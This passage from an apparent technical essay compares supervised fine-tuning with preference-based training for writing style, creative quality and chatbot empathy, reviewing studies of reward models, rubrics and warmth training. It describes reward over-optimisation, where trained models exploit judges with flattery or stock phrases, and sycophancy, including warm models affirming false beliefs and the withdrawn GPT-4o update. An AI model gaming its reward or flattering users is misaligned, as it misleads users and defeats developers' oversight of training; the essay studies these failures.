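| SFT, 2 passes | 29.96 | 4.60% | 8.95% |
| SFT, 6 passes | 24.22 | 4.97% | 9.75% |
| SPIN | 28.29 | 4.29% | 5.81% |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 | 13.23% | 12.47% |

More SFT made the average worse, so the gain did not come simply from training for longer. SPIN also fell below SFT on average, although the paper's text describes it as an improvement. The new method's raw win rates may overstate its gain in conversation, because part of the advantage may come from longer responses. When the team added 9,000 demonstrations by GPT-4 to the SFT stage, the method still raised the raw win rates of both models, but the length-adjusted rates fell slightly, from 22.63% to 21.73% for Mistral-7B and from 19.72% to 19.20% for Llama-3-8B.

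On Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 41.49% on following instructions, against 31.06% for PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences. This is some evidence that preference labels aren't essential, but the comparison used only one reward model, and the runs differed in length. The method also used prompts that the SFT baselines never saw, so training on the model's own outputs may not account for all of its gains over them.

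*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) uses a different reward. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a separate network turns each response and the demonstration into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity of the response's vector and the demonstration's, which is highest when they point in the same direction. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* notes that ordinary SFT can be written as reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact copy of the demonstration. RLSR gives partial credit for similar meaning, so "Oh no, I'm sorry, that's awful" can score well against a differently worded condolence. This addresses Goldberg's complaint about prescribed wording.

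The team trained three models on two sets of 100,000 demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on one of the sets, had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 21.01% with SFT, 26.34% with RLSR and 30.73% with SFT followed by RLSR. The combination beat SFT alone for all three models on both data sets. It also raised the same Qwen model's creative writing score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 0.8 to 3.1, a large relative gain from a very low start.

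RLSR without SFT was less reliable. On the other data set, Llama-3.1-8B followed 58.39% of checkable instructions after SFT but only 20.62% after RLSR, barely more than before any fine-tuning. Rewarding similarity in meaning apparently did not teach the model to follow formatting details. Wang and colleagues also compared the two-stage version with SFT alone rather than with longer SFT, so some of its gain may come from extra computation.

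Both methods keep the demonstrations and change how the model learns from them. Their gains suggest that some of the benefit usually credited to preference labels comes from scoring the model's own outputs, which does not require anyone to compare two responses. Preference labels may still help, particularly with tone, where neither study tested its reward against one based on human comparisons. Besides the demonstrations, one reward uses the pretrained model as a baseline, and the other uses a network that already represents meaning.

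### The claim that survives

SFT can teach style, and its loss can use judgements. However, demonstrations chosen without looking at the model's outputs do not directly show which of the model's plausible responses are better. When those responses differ in ways that matter, and the examples do not already teach the model which to prefer, the model benefits from a signal that distinguishes between them.

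That signal does not have to be a preference label, but preference labels are most justified where signals that are easier to obtain, such as similarity to an example, fail. A joke with its punchline spoiled may be very close in meaning to the original, and a model may give the two similar probabilities, but a person who reads both can choose between them. That choice may still not reflect the quality the developer wants.

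## What preference labels measure and what they miss

The case for preference labels assumes that judges choose responses for the quality the developer wants, and that a reward model can learn this quality from their choices. Either assumption can fail. Judges who are asked to pick the funnier joke may pick the shorter one, or they may pick the funnier one while the reward model learns only that the chosen jokes tended to be short.

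### Pairs without obvious mistakes

In ordinary preference data, one response is often plainly worse because it gets a fact wrong or ignores part of the request. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), Ying, Li and colleagues tried to remove such differences and test whether models could still predict people's choices. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, appeared in October 2025 and contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

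Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, including poems, eulogies and advertising copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

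Eleven annotators from a professional service scored the rest. All had passed a test in criticising creative texts and completed eight hours of training, which included discussing 50 practice examples. They gave a 3 to original work fit for publication, a 2 to competent but predictable work, a 1 to formulaic work and a 0 to unusable work. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the two texts were not too different in length.

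The agreement rule is weaker than it sounds, because two of three annotators will always prefer the same text unless someone gives both texts the same score. The gap in scores is more reassuring, with English winners averaging 2.9 and losers 1.6. However, the texts were only loosely matched for length. English winners averaged 1,450 words (median 962) and losers 840 (median 792).

The team tested 21 models. Four were scalar reward models, which output a single number for each text, and three were reasoning reward models, which write out an assessment first. The other 14 were general language models acting as judges.

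| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B (scalar) | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (scalar) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasoning) | 81.8% | 73.3% |
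| 14 model judges (range) | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |

Across both languages, the scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the model judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's abstract contrasts these figures with 81.8% for reasoning reward models. Only one reasoning model reached that score, and only in English. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%.

Two discrepancies also give reason to doubt the 81.8% figure. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 59.8% on the same benchmark and does not explain the difference, although its figure for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, 57.4%, is close to the original. The discussion in *Beyond Correctness* also puts the best bilingual reward model at 62.5%, which contradicts the paper's table.

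The table also seems to contain a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B come from different developers, but their English scores are identical in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, so at least one of the two rows is probably wrong.

The researchers also emphasise how much each model's accuracy varied by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8% in extreme cases. Both figures are for Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh. If the category had only 11 pairs, the lowest score is two correct answers and the highest is nine, so neither is good evidence about a model's taste in poetry.

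### Why accuracy near chance does not make the labels empty

A reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons without having learned anything about style. Suppose one response is plainly faulty in 80% of pairs. The reward model picks the sound response in 95% of those pairs and guesses on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. On a benchmark that removes the faulty responses, the same model's accuracy falls to 50%.

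The fall shows what the reward model learned from earlier data, but it doesn't mean the new labels are arbitrary. If they were, models could only guess, and guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between about 47% and 53% in 95 of 100 tests. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, scored 68.7% in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. Something in the texts, possibly including their length, therefore predicts the annotators' choices.

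Judges trained on comparisons of creative writing can do better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and it correctly predicted readers' votes in 79% of new pairs. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, since votes also reflect ordinary faults in the writing. Still, the result suggests that general-purpose reward models do poorly on creative writing partly because they were trained on other kinds of comparisons.

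Ying's team do not report how often a new annotator would agree with WritingPreferenceBench's labels, so it is unclear how high a perfect judge would score. If that agreement rate were 70%, Doubao's 68.7% would be close to the highest score possible, but if it were 95%, even the best judges would be missing most of what the annotators saw.

### When training finds the judge's mistakes

A reward model that scores almost every reply correctly can still be a bad target for training. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are good, with a true quality of 1, and nearly all the others are ordinary, with a quality of 0. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. But one reply in a thousand contains a trick, such as flattery or a stock phrase, that the reward model overrates. These replies have a true quality of −2, but the reward model gives them a score of 3.

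The optimum formula from the first section shows what happens as the penalty β gets weaker.

| | Share of trick replies | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| β = 0.3 | 86% | 2.68 | −1.60 |

In over-optimisation, true quality improves at first, then collapses while the reward model's score keeps rising. A test on the model's replies from before training would hardly detect the problem, because the reward model judges 99.9% of them correctly, and the replies it misjudges become common during training.

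A reward model's scores can rise while quality measured by a separate standard falls. Stiennon's team saw this pattern in summaries, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton later studied it in a 2023 paper on scaling laws, which Raychev and colleagues cite for this observation.

Raychev's team studied the problem in creative writing. They used their 32-billion-parameter judge in place of human readers and trained smaller judges to reproduce its judgments. A language model then wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge picked one, and the team used DPO to train the model on that choice. The large judge rated the model's progress on an Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players.

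In one run, the writer and the small judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The writer's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the last measurement. On the usual Elo scale, the writer at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the last version measured.

The reasoning judges agreed with the large judge on a fixed set of story pairs more often than the verdict-only judges did, but writers trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for training, because the writer soon produces stories unlike those in the set.

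The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain than the decline within a run. The large judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A different, larger model preferred those writers' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Weakening the penalty by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 did not cause a collapse. It raised the peak rating from about 357 to 1,122, so over-optimisation depends on the judge and the amount of training as well as on β.

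High ratings could also hide repetition. At the peak of one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. Someone who compares two stories written for the same prompt cannot see that the model starts nearly every story that way.

### Familiar text and the loss of variety

Variety is a property of many responses, so a label on one pair cannot record it. Several reviews conclude that preference training reduces variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues, first released in 2023, for the finding that such training concentrates probability on a narrow set of responses. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. However,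 TruthfulQA asks factual questions, so a model should repeat its answer if the answer is true.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), SFT has no built-in tendency to make outputs more or less varied than the training examples. Either can happen, depending on the model and data. Training data can also cause repetition directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's repeated stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

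One way preference training reduces variety is by amplifying a majority's taste, as in the grief example. It can also reduce variety among responses of equal quality, if judges have a slight bias towards familiar text. Let q(x, y) be a response's quality, and suppose the judges' choices reflect this reward:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

The second term favours text that the starting model already finds likely, and α sets the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum formula gives

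π⋆(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β)

Suppose a model compares time to a river 80% of the time and to a weaver 20% of the time, and the two metaphors are equally good. If α is 0, the odds stay at 4 to 1 for any β. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 16 to 1, so the weaver's share falls to 6%. If α stays at 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the odds are 4,096 to 1, so the model almost never uses the weaver.

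In a 2025 paper on a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues reported evidence of a bias in preference labels. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises it, annotators tended to prefer the response that a pretrained model gave a higher probability, even when both responses were equally correct. A reward model that reproduced these preferences perfectly would keep the bias, and collecting more of the same labels would not remove it.

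It is debatable how much of this preference for familiar text is a bias. The more predictable of two correct responses may also be the clearer one, and in a condolence, a familiar phrase may be the kindest choice. The problem is greatest for tasks such as writing metaphors and jokes, where familiarity makes a response worse.

Verbalized Sampling needs no further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for a list can produce jokes that the model is still able to write but would rarely give if asked for only one. The method does not restore jokes that training has made practically impossible, and the stated probabilities may not match the model's actual probabilities.

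Other remedies change the training. Those listed in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* include DivPO, which favours good but rare responses when it selects training pairs, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. Both methods still learn from comparisons, which suggests that preference training need not reduce variety as much as it often does. But developers have to decide how much weight to give novelty, because the original labels do not contain that information.

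### Reward models that reason first

If scalar reward models rely on shallow cues, making the judge explain its choice might help. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that in creative writing, two texts are easier to compare than to score separately, and that a written critique makes the judge harder to exploit.

The evidence so far is mixed. In WritingPreferenceBench, reasoning gave no consistent advantage among the 14 model judges, and OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, found the opposite of what the argument predicts. One scalar model scored 67.7% on writing, while a model that generates its verdict as text scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning tasks. The paper suggests that surface differences in long texts may distract judges that generate their verdicts as text.

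Newer judges do only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench and found an average accuracy of 57.8%. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 63.8%.

Part of the problem was the order of the texts. When the researchers swapped the two texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 62% of pairs, choosing the text in the same position both times. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, was 58.4%. Each reversed verdict was right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs must have been about 72%. Developers can therefore get better labels by asking twice, with the order swapped, and discarding contradictory verdicts, although they would lose most of the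 pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was much more consistent, reversing its verdict on only 10.6% of pairs, but its accuracy was 55.9%.

### Written criteria as rewards

Another reply is to write down what a good response should contain. In rubric-based training, a judge checks a response against several criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward for a checkable answer, as in mathematics, is the special case with one criterion.

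To score replies to "My dog died yesterday", a developer might give 3 points for acknowledging the loss, 2 for asking about the dog and 1 for avoiding unrequested advice. "I'm so sorry. What was your dog's name?" gets all 6. "I'm so sorry. Here are five ways to cope with grief" gets 3. The separate scores show why the first reply won, which a preference label does not. But "Sorry. Dog's name?" also gets 6, even though most people would find it cold. *Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly argues that scoring each criterion separately limits how finely a judge can distinguish responses and leaves the reward open to gaming.

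Rubric-ARM, a system from Xu and colleagues, uses one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to compare two responses using that rubric, instead of relying on a fixed checklist. Reinforcement learning rewards both models when the second model's choice matches a recorded preference. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% on WritingPreferenceBench, 3.4 points above the best reasoning reward model in the paper's comparison, although none of its training focused on creative writing.

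Training Qwen2.5-7B through repeated rounds of DPO with Rubric-ARM raised its creative score on WildBench from 50.1 to 57.3, compared with 51.9 for a checklist-based method. On another creative writing benchmark, it scored 39.3, just above the 38.8 of another rubric method. Language models score both benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect preferences that the judge models share.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) used detailed, task-specific rewards for writing. Its method raised Qwen2.5-7B's WritingBench score by 7.4 points and the newer Qwen3-8B's by 1.3. WritingBench includes business and academic documents as well as creative work, so these gains do not show that the method improved literary quality.

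Rubrics seem to help most when the criteria are explicit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rubrics raised judges' average accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. On the creative writing pairs, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 52.7% to 57.2%, while the other judges stayed about the same or did slightly worse.

### Expert annotators

Better judges might supply better labels. In Stiennon's work on summaries, training and supervising the judges made their labels much more useful than in the team's earlier work. For creative writing, trained annotators could also counteract the bias towards familiar text. WritingPreferenceBench instructed its annotators to give predictable work a lower score, even when it was competent.

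But such instructions also decide in advance part of what counts as good writing. An annotator trained to reward originality may reject a plain story that most readers would enjoy. Expert labels are therefore more useful to a developer who wants the experts' standard, such as an editor's view of what is publishable, than to one who wants to please ordinary users. They also do not stop a reward model from learning a shortcut. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had more training than most, yet the reward models still predicted their choices poorly.

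### Does a working rubric define the quality?

Even if a rubric could reproduce people's judgements, it would define the quality only if the judge could apply it without already having to judge that quality. Anyone can check whether a reply contains a list, but checking whether it "feels sincere" still requires judging sincerity, so that criterion names the quality without defining it. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their instructions to the judge, separating objective rules, such as a word limit, from subjective demands, such as being creative.

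Their rubrics also change with every prompt, and the model that writes them learned from preference labels. Thousands of prompt-specific rubrics are not a general formula for good writing, but they may still be useful, because people can often explain what is wrong with a particular reply even if they cannot define a good one.

Over-optimisation is a stricter test of whether a rubric fully defines a quality. If it did, a model could keep optimising for the score without ever producing anything people recognised as bad. The grief rubric fails this test because a model can satisfy it by writing "Sorry. Dog's name?". A developer could add a criterion for warmth, but would then need either a rule that defines warmth or a judge who can recognise it.

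If a written criterion can replace judgement, there is less need for preference labels. *Writer-R1* (2026) gives its rubrics to the writing model as instructions and also uses them to calculate rewards. An editor could use the same criteria to select or correct demonstrations for SFT. Comparisons are most valuable for judging the aspects of quality that people can't write down as criteria.

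## Chatbot tone and empathy

A developer who wants a warmer chatbot has to decide whether to target tone, perceived empathy or helpful support. Tone is how a reply sounds, which anyone can judge from the text. Perceived empathy is whether the user feels understood, which only that user can report. Helpful support is whether the user ends up better off, which may take days or weeks to become clear.

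Suppose a user writes, "My sister hasn't answered me for three days. She obviously hates me. I'm going to tell the whole family what she did." The table shows one plausible ranking of three replies, from best (1) to worst (3).

| Reply | Tone | Perceived empathy | Helpful support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh no, I'm so sorry! Sending you a huge hug. It'll all work out!" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "Three days of silence from your own sister must really hurt. You have every right to tell them." | 2 | 1 | 3 |
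| "Ring her before you tell anyone. She may be ill, and you can't take it back afterwards." | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first reply would suit almost any unhappy message, so the user may not feel understood. The second names what hurts and then approves a plan the user may regret. The third is brisk, but its advice is the most likely to help. A user who had to pick a favourite straight away would probably choose the second.

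A better reply could acknowledge the hurt and then suggest calling the sister, so the three qualities don't have to conflict. But a model can improve on one without improving on the others.

### Copying a warm tone

SFT can teach tone fairly easily. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used it to make five models sound warmer, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Its instructions, published in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy specific to the user's situation, validate the user's feelings and write in the informal style of a trusted friend, without changing any facts. The researchers then trained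 the five models on the rewritten replies, without preference labels.

The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2 to compare how likely a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". A reply that was more likely after the first kind of phrase counted as warmer. Scores on 1,500 new prompts rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than the originals. Fewer than 4,000 demonstrations were enough to change the tone of five quite different models.

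The models also became less accurate, although the rewriting was supposed to leave the facts unchanged. Ibrahim's team tested each model before and after training on four sets of questions with clear answers, using GPT-4o to grade the replies. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The simple average is 6.8 points, or 7.4 in a regression that adjusts for task and model. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than any of these averages.

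The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |

In the paper's example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming a user's belief whether or not it is true. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

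### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team checked whether the warm style itself caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). Errors after cold training ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. The warm models' replies were also shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

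Standard benchmarks mostly did not reveal the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests could easily have concluded that the training had changed only the tone.

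Ibrahim and colleagues then put the same warmth instructions in the prompts of three original models instead of fine-tuning them. Accuracy fell again, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. This suggests that SFT did not create the link between warmth and agreement. The researchers suspect the models learned it from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other.

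If so, the demonstrations were ambiguous, because warm and accurate replies to ordinary questions fit both the rule "be kind" and the rule "be kind and agree". To separate the two rules, the data would need examples in which a kind reply tells the user they are wrong. The team suggests adding such examples, perhaps from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they tested neither. The side effect is therefore a reason to choose demonstrations more carefully, but it does not establish that SFT cannot teach a model to be both warm and accurate.

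The study has other limits. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Their developers had also already trained them, so the result applies to SFT added to that training, not to SFT alone. Questions with clear answers are also a poor match for the message about the sister, where the user has a bad plan rather than a wrong fact. However, the researchers report early evidence that warm models are also more likely to side with users when they shouldn't in personal advice.

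### Personality from essays

A model's personality should show in what it does as well as in its tone. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tried to give models personalities by training them on essays. They had 2,467 essays by people labelled high or low on each of the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, which gives 32 possible profiles.

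The researchers trained four of the models with SFT, DPO and ORPO, which combines imitation and comparison in a single loss. For DPO and ORPO, they paired each essay with essays by people with different profiles and labelled the first as better. They then told each model to adopt each profile in turn, write an essay and fill in a personality questionnaire. A model succeeded only if its answers matched all five traits.

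| Training | Profiles matched by the four models, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| SFT | 6 |
| DPO | 3 |
| ORPO | 5 |
| Expected by chance | 4 |

None of the methods clearly beat chance. The best result in this comparison, 3 profiles out of 32, came from a model that had not been fine-tuned.

The researchers built the pairs from the same personality labels that they used for SFT, and no person judged them, so this result does not show that demonstrations and human judgements work equally well. The test is also strict, because a model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently, would match a whole profile only 8% of the time (0.6⁵), or two to three profiles out of 32. With so few attempts, a modest improvement on single traits would be hard to see.

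Rajput and colleagues also doubt the measurement, because psychologists designed these questionnaires for people to describe themselves, and a model's answers may be weak evidence of how it would treat a user. Nobody read the models' essays to check whether they sounded like the intended personality. SFT made the questionnaire answers less variable, which the researchers interpret as greater reliability. But they calculated the variance across the 32 profiles, so the drop could also mean that the model gave more similar answers whichever profile it was supposed to adopt.

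The researchers' main explanation is that unguided essays contain too few clues to personality. The warmth experiment supports this by contrast, because each rewritten reply showed a model how to answer a particular user in the desired tone. A model trained on an essay about a student's week has to infer how that student would comfort a friend.

### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

Judgements could help chatbots learn empathy if they came from the person receiving the reply. Ordinary preference data is a poor source of judgements about empathy. When Vodrahalli and colleagues inferred the reasons for people's choices on Chatbot Arena, clarity appeared in 48% of choices and accuracy in 29%, but engagement in only 11%. Many of the questions were technical, and few people look for empathy in a technical answer.

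Researchers at Tencent used a simulated user instead. In the method of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. In one case, the user's hidden need is to receive sincere praise and feel that the other person is determined to support them. Each turn has four steps:

1. The chatbot reads the conversation so far and replies.
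2. The simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel.
3. It updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It writes the person's next message in keeping with that score.

The conversation ends when the user reaches their goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. Reinforcement learning uses the final score divided by 100 as the reward for the whole conversation. The model trains on its own conversations, so if it upsets the user in the second turn, it has to deal with an upset user in the third.

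The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios. In some versions, the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Some versions were also trained with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted the chatbot's approach less often. The table gives average final emotion scores for the versions trained with PPO.

| Version of the model | Emotional support | Small talk | Emotional support, demanding user |
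|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Trained without reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| Trained with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 | 59.6 |
| Trained without reasoning, demanding user | 19.8 | – | 25.9 |
| Trained with reasoning, demanding user | 66.4 | – | 44.7 |

The best version scored close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4, and the share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. That version's results in mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points. Without the reasoning step, models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". With GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, they still scored up to 68.3 for emotional support, so fairly generic comfort can earn a good reward.

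These gains are large, but the main comparison is with the original Qwen and five proprietary models, not with a Qwen trained by SFT on good supportive conversations. The experiment therefore shows that the method works by its own measure, but not that SFT on demonstrations would have failed. An obvious baseline would be SFT on the simulated conversations with the highest final scores.

The measure is also open to question. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in score from explicit reasoning about the person. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check an answer against the correct one. Here the score is DeepSeek-V3's estimate of how somebody would feel, with no correct answer to check it against. The team reports that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire on relationships and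 with ratings of empathy in individual replies. That supports using the scores to compare chatbots, but a correlation can stop holding once a model is trained to raise the score, as happens in over-optimisation.

DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in the tests. The test scenarios were new, but a chatbot that had learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3 would do well on them whether or not it pleased people. Scores also depended heavily on how the simulated user behaved in training. When trained with the demanding user, the version without reasoning scored 19.8 on the standard test instead of 61.7. It did worse even when tested with demanding users, apparently because a user who rarely responds well gives a weak model little to learn from.

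The warmth experiment raises the worry that RLVER may also have made its chatbot more likely to agree with false claims. RLVER prompted the chatbot to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, and praise and deeper expressions of empathy became much more common during training. Neither the prompt nor the reward accounted for whether the chatbot had agreed with something false. RLVER checked for side effects with mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests, but Ibrahim's warm models did well on similar benchmarks while telling sad users what they wanted to hear. A better check would include users with false beliefs or bad plans, such as the one who wants to denounce her sister.

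### Writing the character down

Another approach starts from a written description of the character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of character training, the AI companies' term for shaping an assistant's manner and apparent values. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. The humorous character, for example, is willing to tease gently as long as it stays respectful. They trained three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on two kinds of data, one after the other.

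The first stage used DPO on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer came from a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, responding in character, and the rejected one came from the student model responding without any instructions. As in the personality study, nobody compared the two answers. The researchers also added a small SFT term that rewarded the student for imitating the teacher directly, so even this stage was not purely preference training.

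In the second stage, the student generated 10,000 pieces of self-reflection, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The researchers then ran SFT on all 12,000 texts, so the student learned from its own demonstrations. This stage reverses the usual order, in which training on demonstrations comes first.

The researchers tested what the second stage added by having each model continue a conversation that its original, characterless version had started. A classifier then tried to recognise the character from the second reply. Its score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after the DPO stage to 0.95 after both stages for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. SFT therefore seems to have stabilised the tone that preference training had introduced. A third run with extra DPO and no self-written texts would show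 whether the improvement came from the texts or simply from additional training.

GLM 4.5 Air, used as a judge, also rated the final versions more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. However, it had also been the teacher model in their character training. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based measures may be biased or circular and say that human raters would strengthen their findings.

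They report little effect on general ability, except with a deliberately malicious character. But on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Ibrahim's team also used, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with a loving character and to 47.9% with a candid one devoted to human flourishing. Llama and Gemma showed no such drop with the loving character, and Gemma improved slightly. Qwen's drop is well outside the margin of error and resembles the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim's team found in warmer models.

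The candid character is still an interesting alternative to plain warmth. Its description includes telling hard truths, and when the researchers measured which traits the trained models chose to express, it was less inclined to sycophancy than the loving character. Developers can at least write down that a model should be kind and disagree when necessary, but only users can judge whether they feel understood by it.

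### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using a reward that included users' approval. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

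OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, reports that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

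A small calculation shows how such a change can tip the balance. Suppose a candid reply scores one point more than an agreeable reply on the main signal, and the agreeable reply scores two points more on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply's overall advantage is

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The candid reply's advantage disappears when w reaches one third. If the replies start out equally likely and β is 0.2, the preference optimum makes the candid reply about 7 times as likely as the agreeable one at w = 0.2. At w = 0.5, it makes the agreeable reply about 12 times as likely as the candid one. These invented numbers illustrate how a signal that is harmless at a low weight can reverse a model's behaviour at a higher one.

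OpenAI called its account an early assessment and listed other changes, including to memory, that may have contributed to the problem, so the account does not prove that thumbs-up ratings caused it. The episode counts against treating a user's approval as a measure of quality, but not against judgements in general, since the signal that had restrained sycophancy was also a reward.

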